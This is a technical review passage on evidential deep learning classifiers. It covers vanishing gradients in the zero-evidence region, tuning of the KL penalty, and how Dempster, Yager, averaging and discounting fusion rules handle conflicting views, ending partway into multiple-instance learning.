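An evidential network must learn from single inputs before its outputs can be usefully combined, and on some ordinary classification tasks it learns poorly or not at all. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. With a softmax output, the network classified 76% of the test images correctly. With the 2018 combination of ReLU activation and squared-error loss, it classified 36% correctly, even without the KL penalty. Pandey and Yu traced the gap to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence. The network learns nothing from these examples, even though they are labeled.

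### No evidence, no gradient

Training changes a network's weights by means of gradients. The gradient for a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises, and each training step moves the logit in the direction that lowers the loss. In an evidential network the gradient for class k is a product:

(change in loss per unit of evidence eₖ) × (change in eₖ per unit of logit oₖ).

The second factor is the slope of the activation, the function that turns logits into evidence. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive logits and 0 for negative ones. If all the logits are negative, both the evidence and the slope are zero for every class. The gradients are then zero too, whatever the label or the loss.

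Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are (−1, −1, −1). ReLU turns them into evidence of (0, 0, 0), so the Dirichlet parameters are (1, 1, 1) and S is 3. The simplest evidential loss is the log loss, −log(α₁/S), the negative logarithm of the correct class's mean probability. Its rate of change with e₁ is

1/S − 1/α₁ = 1/3 − 1 = −0.67.

More evidence for the correct class would therefore lower the loss. But the slope of ReLU at −1 is 0, and −0.67 × 0 = 0, so no correction reaches the weights. With the squared-error loss, the first factor is −0.49 and the product is still zero. A softmax network with the same logits has a gradient of −0.67, so it learns from the example.

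An example can reach this state when training corrects a mistake. Suppose the logits are (−1, 5, −1), so the network gives five units of evidence to a wrong class. The correct class has a negative logit and a gradient of zero, so its evidence cannot grow. The wrong class has a gradient of 1/S = 1/8, which lowers its logit. If this continues until the logit falls below zero, the network gives no evidence to any class, including the correct one, and the example stops contributing to training. Pandey and Yu call the set of such outputs the zero-evidence region.

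Training on other examples can still move this one out of the region, because all examples share the same weights and an update for one image may raise the logits of another. If the whole training set enters the region, the gradient of the loss is zero and the loss can no longer change the weights.

A similar problem occurs in the inner layers of networks, where a ReLU unit that always receives negative input stops learning. The usual remedy there is a variant such as leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative value through. Pandey and Yu point out that this doesn't suit the output layer of an evidential network, because evidence is a kind of count and cannot be negative.

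### Smoother activations

Softplus, log(1 + exp(o)), and the exponential function, exp(o), both have a positive slope everywhere, so the gradient is never exactly zero, but it does become very small. The table gives the gradient for the correct class under the log loss when all three logits are equal.

| Value of each logit | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Softmax network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
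| −1 | 0 | −0.137 | −0.179 | −0.667 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.030 | −0.032 | −0.667 |
| −8 | 0 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | −0.667 |

At a logit of −8, an example has about three thousand times less influence than it would have in a softmax network. Pandey and Yu argue that the exponential is the best of the three activations because it gives the largest updates when all logits are negative. However, the slope of the exponential is 1 + exp(o) times that of softplus, where o is the logit. This ratio approaches 1 as the logit falls, so the exponential has almost no advantage over softplus at very negative logits, where larger updates are most needed.

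The exponential has a clearer advantage when the network is confidently wrong. If a wrong class has 97 units of evidence and the other two classes have almost none, S is about 100 and each unit of wrong evidence changes the log loss by 0.01. ReLU and softplus have slopes of about 1, so the gradient is 0.01 and the network barely learns from the error. The exponential has a slope of 97, so the gradient is 0.97, close to that of a softmax network.

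### How the KL penalty adds to the problem

The KL penalty cannot move an example out of the zero-evidence region, because its gradient passes through the same activation slopes and it contains no term for the correct class. It only lowers the evidence for wrong classes, which moves examples closer to that region.

The penalty is meant to do this to examples the network cannot classify correctly. Early in training, the network cannot yet classify most examples correctly, so Sensoy and colleagues phased the penalty in.

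Whether ten epochs of annealing are enough depends heavily on the number of classes. Suppose a network cannot yet tell the classes apart and gives one unit of evidence to every class for every input. The losses for one example are then as follows.

| Classes | Log loss | Squared-error loss | KL penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 11.57 |
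| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 115.9 |

The penalty grows almost in proportion to the number of classes. The log loss grows slowly and is the same at every uniform level of evidence, so it doesn't stop the penalty from reducing the evidence. The squared-error loss never exceeds 2. With a hundred classes, removing all the evidence would raise this loss by only 0.005 and eliminate the penalty, which would lower the total loss at any KL weight above about 0.0004. A network avoids this only if it learns to distinguish the classes before the penalty removes the evidence.

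### What happened in the experiments

In their smallest experiment, Pandey and Yu trained a network on four MNIST digits. They used the LeNet network from the 2018 paper without its dropout, and trained it with ReLU, the squared-error loss and no KL penalty. Training accuracy rose to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there. The network learned the 3 and the 6, but its total evidence for the other two images fell to zero and was still zero after a hundred iterations. A softmax version soon classified all four correctly. Memorising four images is about the easiest task for a neural network, so the result isolates the fault well, but it is little evidence of how often the fault occurs in practice.

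The next table gives test accuracy, in per cent, from larger experiments using the squared-error loss with the KL penalty at its full weight of 1.0, phased in over ten epochs as in 2018. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| | Softmax network | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 49.7 | 93.5 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

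A model that names the same category for every CIFAR-100 image gets 1% accuracy. The ReLU result on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so some runs were far more accurate than others with identical settings. With the KL weight reduced to 0.1, the same network averaged 95.2%.

The exponential did much worse than softplus on CIFAR-10, which does not fit the claim that it is the best activation, possibly because the exponential also strengthens the penalty. According to Pandey and Yu's gradient analysis, the penalty's gradient for very large wrong evidence approaches zero under ReLU and softplus but not under the exponential.

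They also counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images were in or near the zero-evidence region, using the log loss and a KL weight of 1.0. Their threshold was an average of 0.01 units of evidence per class, which corresponds to a vacuity of 0.99. All 50,000 images were below it with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential and 29,483 with softplus. Test accuracy rose in the same order, from 1.0% to 2.6% to 37.6%. For a ReLU network with a lower KL weight, a plot of 500 training images arranged by similarity showed the images without evidence scattered among the rest, not confined to one unusual group.

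These counts alone do not prove that vanishing gradients caused the poor accuracy, because a heavy penalty lowers evidence by design. A better test is to restore the gradient while keeping the penalty.

### The correction

Pandey and Yu did this by adding a term to the loss of the exponential network:

−v × log(evidence for the correct class),

where v is the vacuity, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. Under the exponential activation, the logarithm of the evidence is the logit itself, so the term adds exactly −v to the correct class's gradient. In the example with logits of −8, this changes the gradient from −0.0002 to about −1. As evidence accumulates, vacuity falls and the term fades, leaving the ordinary loss in charge.

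The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the log loss. The softmax network scored 75.7%.

| KL weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.01 | 54.2 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62.3 |

At a KL weight of 1, the correction raised accuracy from 2.6% to 68.6% and cut the number of training images below the evidence threshold from 48,318 to 30. This strongly supports the explanation, because the penalty was the same in both cases. At low weights the correction made almost no difference. It mainly helps when the KL weight is badly chosen, and even then not always. On CIFAR-10, with the squared-error loss and a weight of 50, the corrected network averaged only 27% accuracy.

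The exponential network in the table did best without the penalty, but Pandey and Yu found that a network trained this way reports low vacuity for all test images, which defeats the purpose of an evidential network. The user has to find a penalty weight that is large enough to make vacuity informative and small enough to let the network learn.

### The generalised version of 2025

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, from December 2025, extends the correction to other activations. It replaces the logarithm of the evidence with the logit of the correct class, and switches the term off once that logit is positive. It also proposes an activation equal to exp(o) for negative logits and o + 1 for positive ones. This keeps the exponential's gradient near zero evidence but prevents the evidence from growing exponentially when logits are large.

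On standard tasks the gains were small. The correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.5–75.8% to 75.9–76.1%, depending on the activation. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, all three corrected networks scored about 90.6%, up from 90.0–90.3%. The gains were much larger when the networks learned a hundred classes from a few images per class, with a KL weight of 1.0.

| Activation | One image per class | With correction | Five images per class | With correction |
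|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Softplus | 38.9 | 46.6 | 47.9 | 74.1 |
| Exponential | 37.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 | 77.0 |
| New activation | 36.8 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The correction also improved the detection of unfamiliar images in the task with five images per class. The probability that an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The score was 1 minus the largest class probability, so this result does not show that vacuity improved.

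At a KL weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%, but it also raised calibration error from 1.6% to 26.4%, because the corrected network's confidence was far below its accuracy. The uncorrected network's calibration error was low only because its confidence was about as low as its accuracy, so anyone who chose between the two on calibration error alone would pick the one that had failed to learn.

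Results for ReLU also varied between the two papers. Both used a Swin Transformer, a recent type of image network, trained on Tiny-ImageNet with the log loss. The ReLU version scored 85.3% in the 2023 paper and 33.1% in the 2025 paper, while the softplus and exponential versions scored between 85% and 91% in both.

### Settings in a current library

The KL weight needs substantial adjustment between datasets. For their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues trained evidential networks with the exponential activation and the squared-error loss. They raised the KL weight to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01 over 5 epochs on ImageNet. They published these settings with their software library, probly.

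The hundredfold difference in weight almost exactly offsets the difference in the number of classes. For the network that gives one unit of evidence to every class, the weighted penalty is 1.14 with ten classes and a weight of 1.0, and 1.16 with a thousand classes and a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 1.0, the penalty on ImageNet would have been 116.

On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues used the same activation, loss, final KL weight and number of training epochs as Pandey and Yu did for the 19.0% in the accuracy table above, and also a ResNet18. Their network scored 0.987 on selective prediction, where a network with 19% accuracy could not score above 0.51, so it had clearly learned the task. Its slower annealing probably explains much of the difference, since it had ten times as long to separate the classes before the penalty reached full strength. But Hofman and colleagues also kept whichever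 version of the network did best on validation data during training. That version may date from before the penalty reached full weight, in which case their results would not show a later collapse.

A complete failure to learn cannot explain why the evidential networks scored below plain softmax networks, but a partial loss of training signal might have contributed.

### A defect of the method or of its use

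The published recipe is partly responsible for this failure. The 2018 paper gives ReLU as its example of an activation and sets the KL weight by a formula that does not depend on the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues tested this recipe on tasks with five and ten classes, where it worked. Someone who follows it exactly on a hundred classes may get a network that has learned nothing.

The fault lies in the training objective and its settings, not in the Dirichlet output. A network can represent the same opinions with another activation, and with a suitable KL weight it can match softmax accuracy on CIFAR-100. In 2023, Pandey and Yu called the problem a fundamental limitation of evidential models. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* mostly describes it more narrowly, as a learning freeze that depends on the activation, and adds that high uncertainty far from the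 training data is an intended effect of the penalty. The narrower description fits the evidence better. Researchers have had a published correction since 2023, but they still have to tune the KL weight.

Ordinary checks also reveal the fault:

- Vacuity is near 1 on the training data. High vacuity is desirable on unfamiliar inputs, but not on examples whose labels the network has seen many times.
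- Very different inputs produce almost identical outputs, with every Dirichlet parameter close to 1.
- The main loss stays at its value for zero evidence, which for the log loss is log K, or 4.61 with a hundred classes.
- Accuracy equals the share of a single class, or varies widely between runs that differ only in their random starting point.
- The network cannot memorise a handful of training examples.
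- The same network learns normally with a softmax output or with the KL weight set to zero.

The checks on vacuity and on the outputs matter most when a network gives the same answer for every input. If a network has no evidence for any class, all classes tie, and software commonly chooses the first. But a network can also choose the most common class every time with plenty of evidence for it. Its vacuity on the training data would then be low, so the zero-evidence region could not be the cause.

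## When two views contradict each other

Combining the outputs of evidential networks with a fusion rule can mislead users, even when the networks have learned their task. The clearest case is when two views of one object strongly support different classes. This case comes from research that otherwise shows evidential networks doing well on several inputs.

### One network for each view

In 2021, Han and colleagues designed Trusted Multi-View Classification (TMC) for views whose quality varies from case to case. A magnetic resonance scan may be enough to diagnose one patient while another needs a PET scan, so a fixed weight for each kind of scan would not suit both. TMC has a separate evidential network for each view and fuses their opinions with the reduced Dempster rule. A view with little evidence has high vacuity, so it hardly affects the result.

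The networks are trained together with one loss for each view and one for the fused opinion. Each loss combines the average cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution with the KL penalty.

The table compares TMC's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a single evidential network that used only the best view.

| Dataset | Views | Best single view | TMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Six sets of image features | 97.7 | 98.5 |
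| CUB (ten kinds of bird) | Photograph and text | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| PIE (faces of 68 people) | Three sets of image features | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | Features from two image networks | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Scene15 (places) | Three sets of image features | 46.4 | 67.7 |
| HMDB (filmed actions) | Two sets of video features | 59.9 | 65.3 |

TMC had more information than its competitor here, so the fusion rule explains only part of the gain. On two further datasets, Han and colleagues made a fairer comparison by joining the features of both views and giving them to one evidential network. On Food101, which pairs photographs of dishes with text from web pages, the best single view reached 87.4%, the joined features 90.5% and TMC 91.3%. On objects recorded in colour and depth, the figures were 57.8%, 64.5% and 66.2%. Most of the improvement came from having both views, and fusing opinions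 added one or two points.

When Han and colleagues added random noise to half of the views, the competing methods lost much of their accuracy and TMC lost less. TMC misclassified all five of the Food101 cases with the highest vacuity, where the text consisted of garbled characters or website menus with no recipe. It correctly classified the five cases with the lowest vacuity, where the text named the dish.

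Noise and garbled text remove information from a view, so a network that works as intended produces little evidence from it, and the fusion rule gives the view little weight. A clear photograph of the wrong object is more dangerous because its network will produce plenty of evidence for the wrong class. Han and colleagues did not test this case.

### Two confident views that disagree

Suppose view A gives class 1 a belief mass of 0.9 and has a vacuity of 0.1, while view B gives class 2 a belief mass of 0.9 and also has a vacuity of 0.1. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses:

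- Belief in class 1 times belief in class 2 is 0.81. This product is contradictory, so the rule discards it.
- Belief in class 1 times B's vacuity is 0.09, which goes to class 1.
- Belief in class 2 times A's vacuity is 0.09, which goes to class 2.
- The product of the two vacuities is 0.01, which remains vacuity.

Only 0.19 of the total mass is left. Dividing by 0.19 gives each class a belief mass of 0.474 and leaves a vacuity of 0.053. The combined prediction is an even split, but its vacuity is about half that of either view.

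Vacuity falls because it depends only on the total evidence, which doubles when the two views are combined. With two classes, a belief mass of 0.9 and a vacuity of 0.1 correspond to 18 units of evidence. Dempster's rule adds the two views' evidence for each class, plus an extra amount for any class that both views support. Here each view supports a different class, so the fused evidence is (18, 18). Vacuity would have fallen further, to 0.01, if both views had supported class 1, but a user who sees only the fused output can't make that comparison.

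If a hospital sent every case with a vacuity above 0.08 to a doctor, it would refer a case with either scan alone but not one with both contradictory scans. The computer's diagnosis would then depend on whatever small difference broke the tie. If the hospital ranked its cases by vacuity, this one would also appear safer than a case with a single clear scan.

Checking the prediction as well as the vacuity reveals an even split, as does dissonance, a measure of conflicting evidence, which is 0.95 here. These checks fail when one view is somewhat more confident. If B has a belief mass of 0.99 and a vacuity of 0.01, which corresponds to 198 units of evidence, the fused evidence is (18, 198). Class 2 then has a probability of 0.91, vacuity is 0.009 and dissonance is only 0.17. All three numbers look reassuring, although one view strongly supports class 1. The conflict is visible in C, the mass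 that the rule discards, which is 0.89. TMC computes C for every pair of opinions but uses it only for rescaling, so a program could report it with almost no extra computation.

Reducing the fused opinion to one score can hide even a conflict between equally strong opinions. *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system that rates possible collaborators by fusing several observers' opinions about three levels of trust. The system assigns the levels scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and reports the expected score. If two observers give equally strong support to the lowest and highest levels, the result is 0.5, the same as if both had chosen the middle level.

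### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh raised a related objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Bezirganyan and colleagues restate it for two views and three classes. The first view assigns a belief mass of 0.99 to class 1 and 0.01 to class 3, and the second assigns 0.99 to class 2 and 0.01 to class 3. Neither view has any vacuity. Class 3 is the only class to which both views assign belief, so the rule keeps only the product 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling then gives class 3 a belief mass of 1, although each view assigned it only 0.01.

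Defenders of the rule reply that the problem is in the inputs. With no vacuity, a belief mass of zero means that a class is impossible. The first view rules out class 2 and the second rules out class 1, so if both are completely reliable, only class 3 remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for independent sources when all classes are equally common, because it multiplies the two lists of probabilities and rescales the result. This fits Jøsang's view that the rule suits constraints better than fallible witnesses. Anyone who doubts a source can discount its opinion before applying the rule, as Shafer proposed.

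The reply is especially strong for evidential networks, because their vacuity is never exactly zero. If each view in Zadeh's example moves 0.01 of belief from its leading class to vacuity, the fused belief masses become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.015. Class 3 wins only when vacuity is below about 0.0001, which requires about 30,000 units of evidence with three classes. An exponential activation produces that much evidence at a logit of about 10.3, so the extreme result is possible, but vacuity falls under conflict even at ordinary levels of evidence.

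Ronald Yager proposed changing the rule so that contradictory mass goes to vacuity. For views A and B, this gives each class a belief mass of 0.09 and a vacuity of 0.82, which is a clear warning. But when a program applies Yager's rule to one pair at a time, the result depends on the order. Suppose a third, independent view has the same opinion as A. The final vacuity is 0.89 if the program fuses the two agreeing views first and then adds B, but 0.16 if it fuses A with B first and then adds the third view.

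### Averaging the evidence

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object to the guarantee that adding a view always lowers vacuity. They imagine two people watching coloured balls come out of a box, one of whom is colour-blind and may call a red ball green. Someone who doesn't know which observer is colour-blind should not become more certain after hearing both.

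Their method, ECML, averages the views' evidence. For A and B this gives a belief mass of 0.45 for each class and a vacuity of 0.1, so vacuity no longer falls, but it doesn't rise either. Xu and colleagues write that they prove uncertainty increases for conflicting cases, but their proposition only shows that fused vacuity rises if the added opinion has a higher vacuity than the original one, whether or not the two opinions support the same class.

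ECML does measure conflict during training. The measure multiplies the distance between two predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities) by the certainty of both opinions:

conflict = distance × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂).

For A and B this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The loss includes this quantity for every pair of views, which encourages the networks to agree on ordinary training cases. But a network can also reduce it in two undesirable ways. It can output less evidence, which lowers the certainty factors. It can also move towards the other views when they are wrong, as *Navigating Conflicting Views* (Lu, Buntine and colleagues, 2024) points out. If most views misclassify a case, the term pulls the correct minority towards the majority.

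Xu and colleagues created conflict in part of the test set by adding noise to some cases and, in others, altering one randomly chosen view so that its class no longer matched the case's label. They used only unaltered cases for training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the ordinary and altered test sets.

| Dataset | Number of views | TMC, ordinary | TMC, altered | ECML, ordinary | ECML, altered |
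|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 98.5 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| PIE | 3 | 91.9 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Scene15 | 3 | 67.7 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 57.0 |
| CUB | 2 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 98.5 | 76.5 |
| HMDB | 2 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Caltech101 | 2 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 |

ECML was more accurate than TMC throughout, but the loss of accuracy is a better measure of how it handles conflict. TMC lost 30 points on PIE and 25 on Scene15, while ECML lost 11 and 19. On all three datasets with only two views, ECML lost slightly more than TMC. Three or more views can outvote an altered one among them, but when there are only two, the opinions alone cannot show which is wrong, and averaging has no advantage in identifying it.

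Later comparisons also cast doubt on ECML's lead on ordinary data. Lu and colleagues ran its official code with their own data preparation, and it scored 72.9% on HMDB, against 73.3% for TMC, and 64.3% on Scene15, against 74.0% for TMC. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the two methods within about a point of each other on five of seven datasets, with ECML four to five points ahead on the other two.

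The evidence about uncertainty is more limited. Xu and colleagues plotted vacuity for CUB after adding noise to half of the test cases. Weak noise barely changed the distribution, and stronger noise raised vacuity. They also altered one of the six views of handwritten digits and found that their conflict measure increased for pairs involving that view. Neither result shows that fused vacuity changes when one view clearly shows the wrong class, and there is no reason in the formula to expect that it would.

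Averaging also fails to reduce uncertainty when independent views agree, so vacuity stays at 0.1 after two such views are combined. With more views, averaging can give the correct class a much lower probability than other rules do. Suppose there are ten classes and each of six views gives the correct class 5 units of evidence. Averaging leaves 5 units and a probability of 0.40. Adding the evidence gives 0.78, and Dempster's rule gives 0.92.

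Zhang and colleagues, who include ECML's lead author, report calibration results that are consistent with this. On handwritten digits, both methods classified 98.0% of cases correctly, but calibration error was 13.3% for TMC and 64.9% for ECML. At that accuracy, an error of 64.9% means that ECML's average confidence was only about one third. Its calibration error was higher than TMC's on all eight datasets they tested. The conflict term may have contributed to ECML's error by discouraging evidence, so these figures do not measure the effect of averaging alone.

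### Discounting views that disagree

Discounted Belief Fusion, a method by Bezirganyan and colleagues, weakens conflicting opinions before fusing them. It gives each view a reliability factor η, which is the product of one term for every other view. Each term shrinks as the view's conflict with that other view grows, so an opinion that contradicts many others loses the most belief.

The conflict measure from ECML illustrates the effect. Suppose each term is 1 minus the conflict and the program averages the discounted opinions. For views A and B, η is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so each belief mass falls from 0.9 to 0.24, and the fused vacuity is 0.76. Bezirganyan and colleagues report that discounting also moves most of the belief mass to vacuity in Zadeh's example. The next table applies the remedies to views A and B. Its last row assumes that a program assigns a trust of 0.95 to A and 0.25 to B when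 they contradict each other, and 0.95 to both when they agree.

| Procedure | Vacuity if the views agree | Vacuity if they conflict | Belief in classes 1 and 2 if they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| Yager's rule | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Discounting by conflict, then averaging | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.12, 0.12 |
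| Discounting by trust, then Dempster's rule | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.82, 0.04 |

Because η is a product, it can become very small when there are many views. If each of ten views conflicts with every other by only 0.1, η is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so all ten lose about 61% of their belief even if they favour the same class. Bezirganyan and colleagues recognise this problem and add a setting, λ, that controls how strongly conflict reduces η, but users have to choose its value. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) makes the discount factors learnable instead, in a system that first fills in missing views.

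Discounting by disagreement also favours the majority. Lu and colleagues illustrate this problem with three observers judging whether the Titanic's route is safe. The captain and a polar bear see only the tip of the iceberg, while a dolphin sees the ice below the surface.

| Observer | Belief in "safe" | Belief in "unsafe" | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dolphin | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
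| Polar bear | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With the same discount as before, η is 0.26 for the captain, 0.33 for the polar bear and 0.11 for the dolphin. The only correct observer loses the most belief. A method that compares opinions can detect that something is wrong, but it needs other information to identify which view is wrong.

### Learning which view to trust

Dempster's rule also gets the Titanic example wrong. It gives "safe" a belief mass of 0.68 and "unsafe" 0.32, and vacuity falls to 0.002, which the paper prints as 0.01. Lu and colleagues correct this by assigning each observer a degree of trust (0.65 for the captain, 0.95 for the dolphin and 0.25 for the polar bear) and discounting each opinion accordingly before applying Dempster's rule. Belief in "unsafe" then rises to 0.70.

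The fused vacuity becomes 0.07 by the formula, or 0.08 in the paper. Lu and colleagues argue that when views conflict, the fused vacuity should exceed the vacuity of every view, but both values are below the captain's starting vacuity of 0.10. The fused vacuity is higher than before mainly because the inputs are now weaker.

Lu and colleagues chose the trust values in the example by hand. In practice, a second evidential network for each view has to learn them. This network receives the view's features and the first network's belief masses, and estimates whether the first network's answer is correct. Its training starts with a warm-up stage, where the label is whether that answer was right. Later stages train the two kinds of network alternately, using the fused loss.

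The method averaged 89.0% accuracy on the six datasets, compared with 86.6% for TMC. Lu and colleagues also applied it to Han and colleagues' 2022 extension of TMC, which adds a view made by joining all the others, and average accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.2%. On Food101 the gains were smaller, from 92.4% to 92.8% without the joined view and from 92.5% to 93.1% with it.

The trust networks account for only part of these gains. On Scene15, TMC scored 74.0% and the full method 77.8%. When Lu and colleagues removed the trust networks but kept the rest of their staged training, accuracy was still 76.8%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the training schedule. The split was similar for the version with the joined view, where accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% without the trust networks and to 82.0% with them.

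They also measured agreement between views with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance. Its average rose from 0.48 to 0.57 without the joined view. But on Food101, kappa was about −0.04 for both TMC and the version with trust, even though their fused answers were right more than 92% of the time. Fused answers can evidently be accurate even when the views agree about as often as they would by chance, probably because one view dominates the result.

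These experiments used ordinary test sets with no deliberately altered views. The design suggests a limit, because each trust network sees only its own view. It can learn that a certain kind of photograph often misleads the classifier, but it can't tell whether a sharp photograph shows the wrong bird, because that requires comparing the photograph with the text. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that at least one view has the correct answer. If the trust values in the last row of the earlier table were swapped, the system would choose the wrong class with the same confidence.

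Zhang and colleagues avoid the first limit with a router, a network that takes all the views as input and weights the evidence from each. The weights add up to 1, and another network contributes evidence from the joined views. They designed the method mainly for networks whose evidence is on different scales. Over eight datasets, its calibration error averaged 18.2%, compared with 26.5% for the best earlier method.

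The router had mostly learned which networks are usually good, but resolving a conflict requires knowing which one is right in that case. Across networks, the correlation between average weight and overall accuracy was 0.78. For individual cases, the correlation between a network's weight and whether its answer was right was only 0.18. The fused evidence is also still an average, so with equal weights on A and B alone, the vacuity would again be 0.1.

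### Measuring conflict separately

If vacuity cannot represent conflict, another option is to measure uncertainty differently. *Deep Fuzzy Multi-view Learning for Reliable Classification* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidential methods underestimate uncertainty under conflict because their estimate depends only on total evidence and the number of classes. Its method, FUML, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with fuzzy memberships, which score each class and need not add up to 1. FUML computes uncertainty from the entropy of the resulting class scores and accounts for conflict between views when fusing them.

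*Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) tests how well such estimates separate ordinary cases from conflicting ones. It sets a threshold that accepts 95% of one group and reports the fraction of the other group that is wrongly accepted. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.95. TUNED and SAEML are recent evidential methods, and R-FUML is the paper's own extension of FUML.

| Dataset | TUNED | SAEML | FUML | R-FUML |
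|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Fashion | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Scene | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| LandUse | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The evidential methods did only slightly better than guessing, and on two datasets there was almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the problem in the worked example also occurs in trained networks. It is weaker evidence against Dirichlet outputs in general, because entropy and dissonance can also be computed from them. The paper reports that R-FUML gains most when conflict is fairly common and calls this a reasonable trade-off, which suggests that the method is less useful when views seldom conflict.

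Views may also agree because they share the same error, so a low conflict score does not always mean they are reliable. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) therefore discounts correlated opinions more strongly. Discounting by disagreement, by contrast, leaves two identical opinions at full strength. To guard against both shared errors and isolated faults, a system has to distinguish habitual correlation between views from agreement on a particular case.

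Some conflicts may come from forcing a model to predict a single class from each view. According to *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026), most evidential methods assume that every view contains enough information to identify the class, and are trained to identify it from each view even when that information is missing. For example, an accurate report from the colour-blind observer would be "red or green", which does not contradict the other observer's "red".

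The full version of Dempster's rule can use such a report because it allows belief in sets of classes. Suppose one observer assigns 0.9 to red and the other assigns 0.9 to the set of red and green, each with a vacuity of 0.1. These opinions do not conflict. The fused opinion gives red 0.9, the set 0.09 and vacuity 0.01, so the second observer leaves the belief in red unchanged. The reduced rule in TMC cannot represent belief in a set, so it must count the second observer's belief as support for red, support for green, or missing evidence. If the network counts it as support for green, the result is a conflict that was not in the view itself.

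## One label for many items

In many tasks, people label whole cases but not the items in them. For example, a scan of a tissue slide can be so large that software has to cut it into thousands of small patches. The pathologist's report gives one label for the slide, such as "tumour" or "healthy", because outlining the tumour on every slide would take too long. Researchers call learning from such data multiple-instance learning. They call the slide a "bag" and each patch an "instance".

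The standard assumption is that a slide is positive if at least one patch contains tumour, and negative if none does. If 1 stands for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, the slide's label is the largest of its patch labels:

Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ).

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies multiple-instance learning outside medicine, to score each step of a solution when only the outcome has a label.

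The fusion rules described earlier treat every item as an opinion on the same question. On a tumour slide, each patch has its own correct answer, so nine healthy patches do not contradict a tenth that contains tumour. Discounting by disagreement helps against a faulty camera but would do harm here. Suppose each of the ten patches has a belief mass of 0.9 for its own class. Discounting with the conflict measure from ECML leaves each healthy patch with 27% of its belief. It leaves the tumour patch with less than a hundred-thousandth, because that patch conflicts with all nine others.

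### Copying the slide's label to every patch

The simplest way to train a patch classifier is to give every patch the label of its slide. Suppose the training data consist of one tumour slide and one healthy slide, each with ten patches. Only one patch on the tumour slide contains tumour, and all the healthy tissue looks alike. The tumour patch gets the correct label. Of the 19 healthy patches, nine are labelled "tumour" and ten are labelled "healthy".

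Any classifier that fits these labels will give healthy tissue a probability of 9/19, or 0.47, of being tumour. It will still rank the patches correctly, because the tumour patch gets a probability near 1. The value 0.47 is actually the probability that a healthy patch drawn at random from the two slides came from the tumour slide. The copied labels therefore train the network to predict the slide's label from one patch, when the user wants the patch's own label. The reverse mismatch arises when a network learns from single items and is then used to classify whole cases. For example, a network trained on one document at a time never learns how several documents about the same company relate to each other.

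A further problem for an evidential network is that its total evidence for healthy tissue now depends on the KL penalty. The table gives the output that minimises the 2018 squared-error loss for a patch of healthy tissue.

| Patch labels | KL weight | Evidence for tumour | Evidence for healthy | Probability of healthy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the slide | 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.53 | Approaches 0 |
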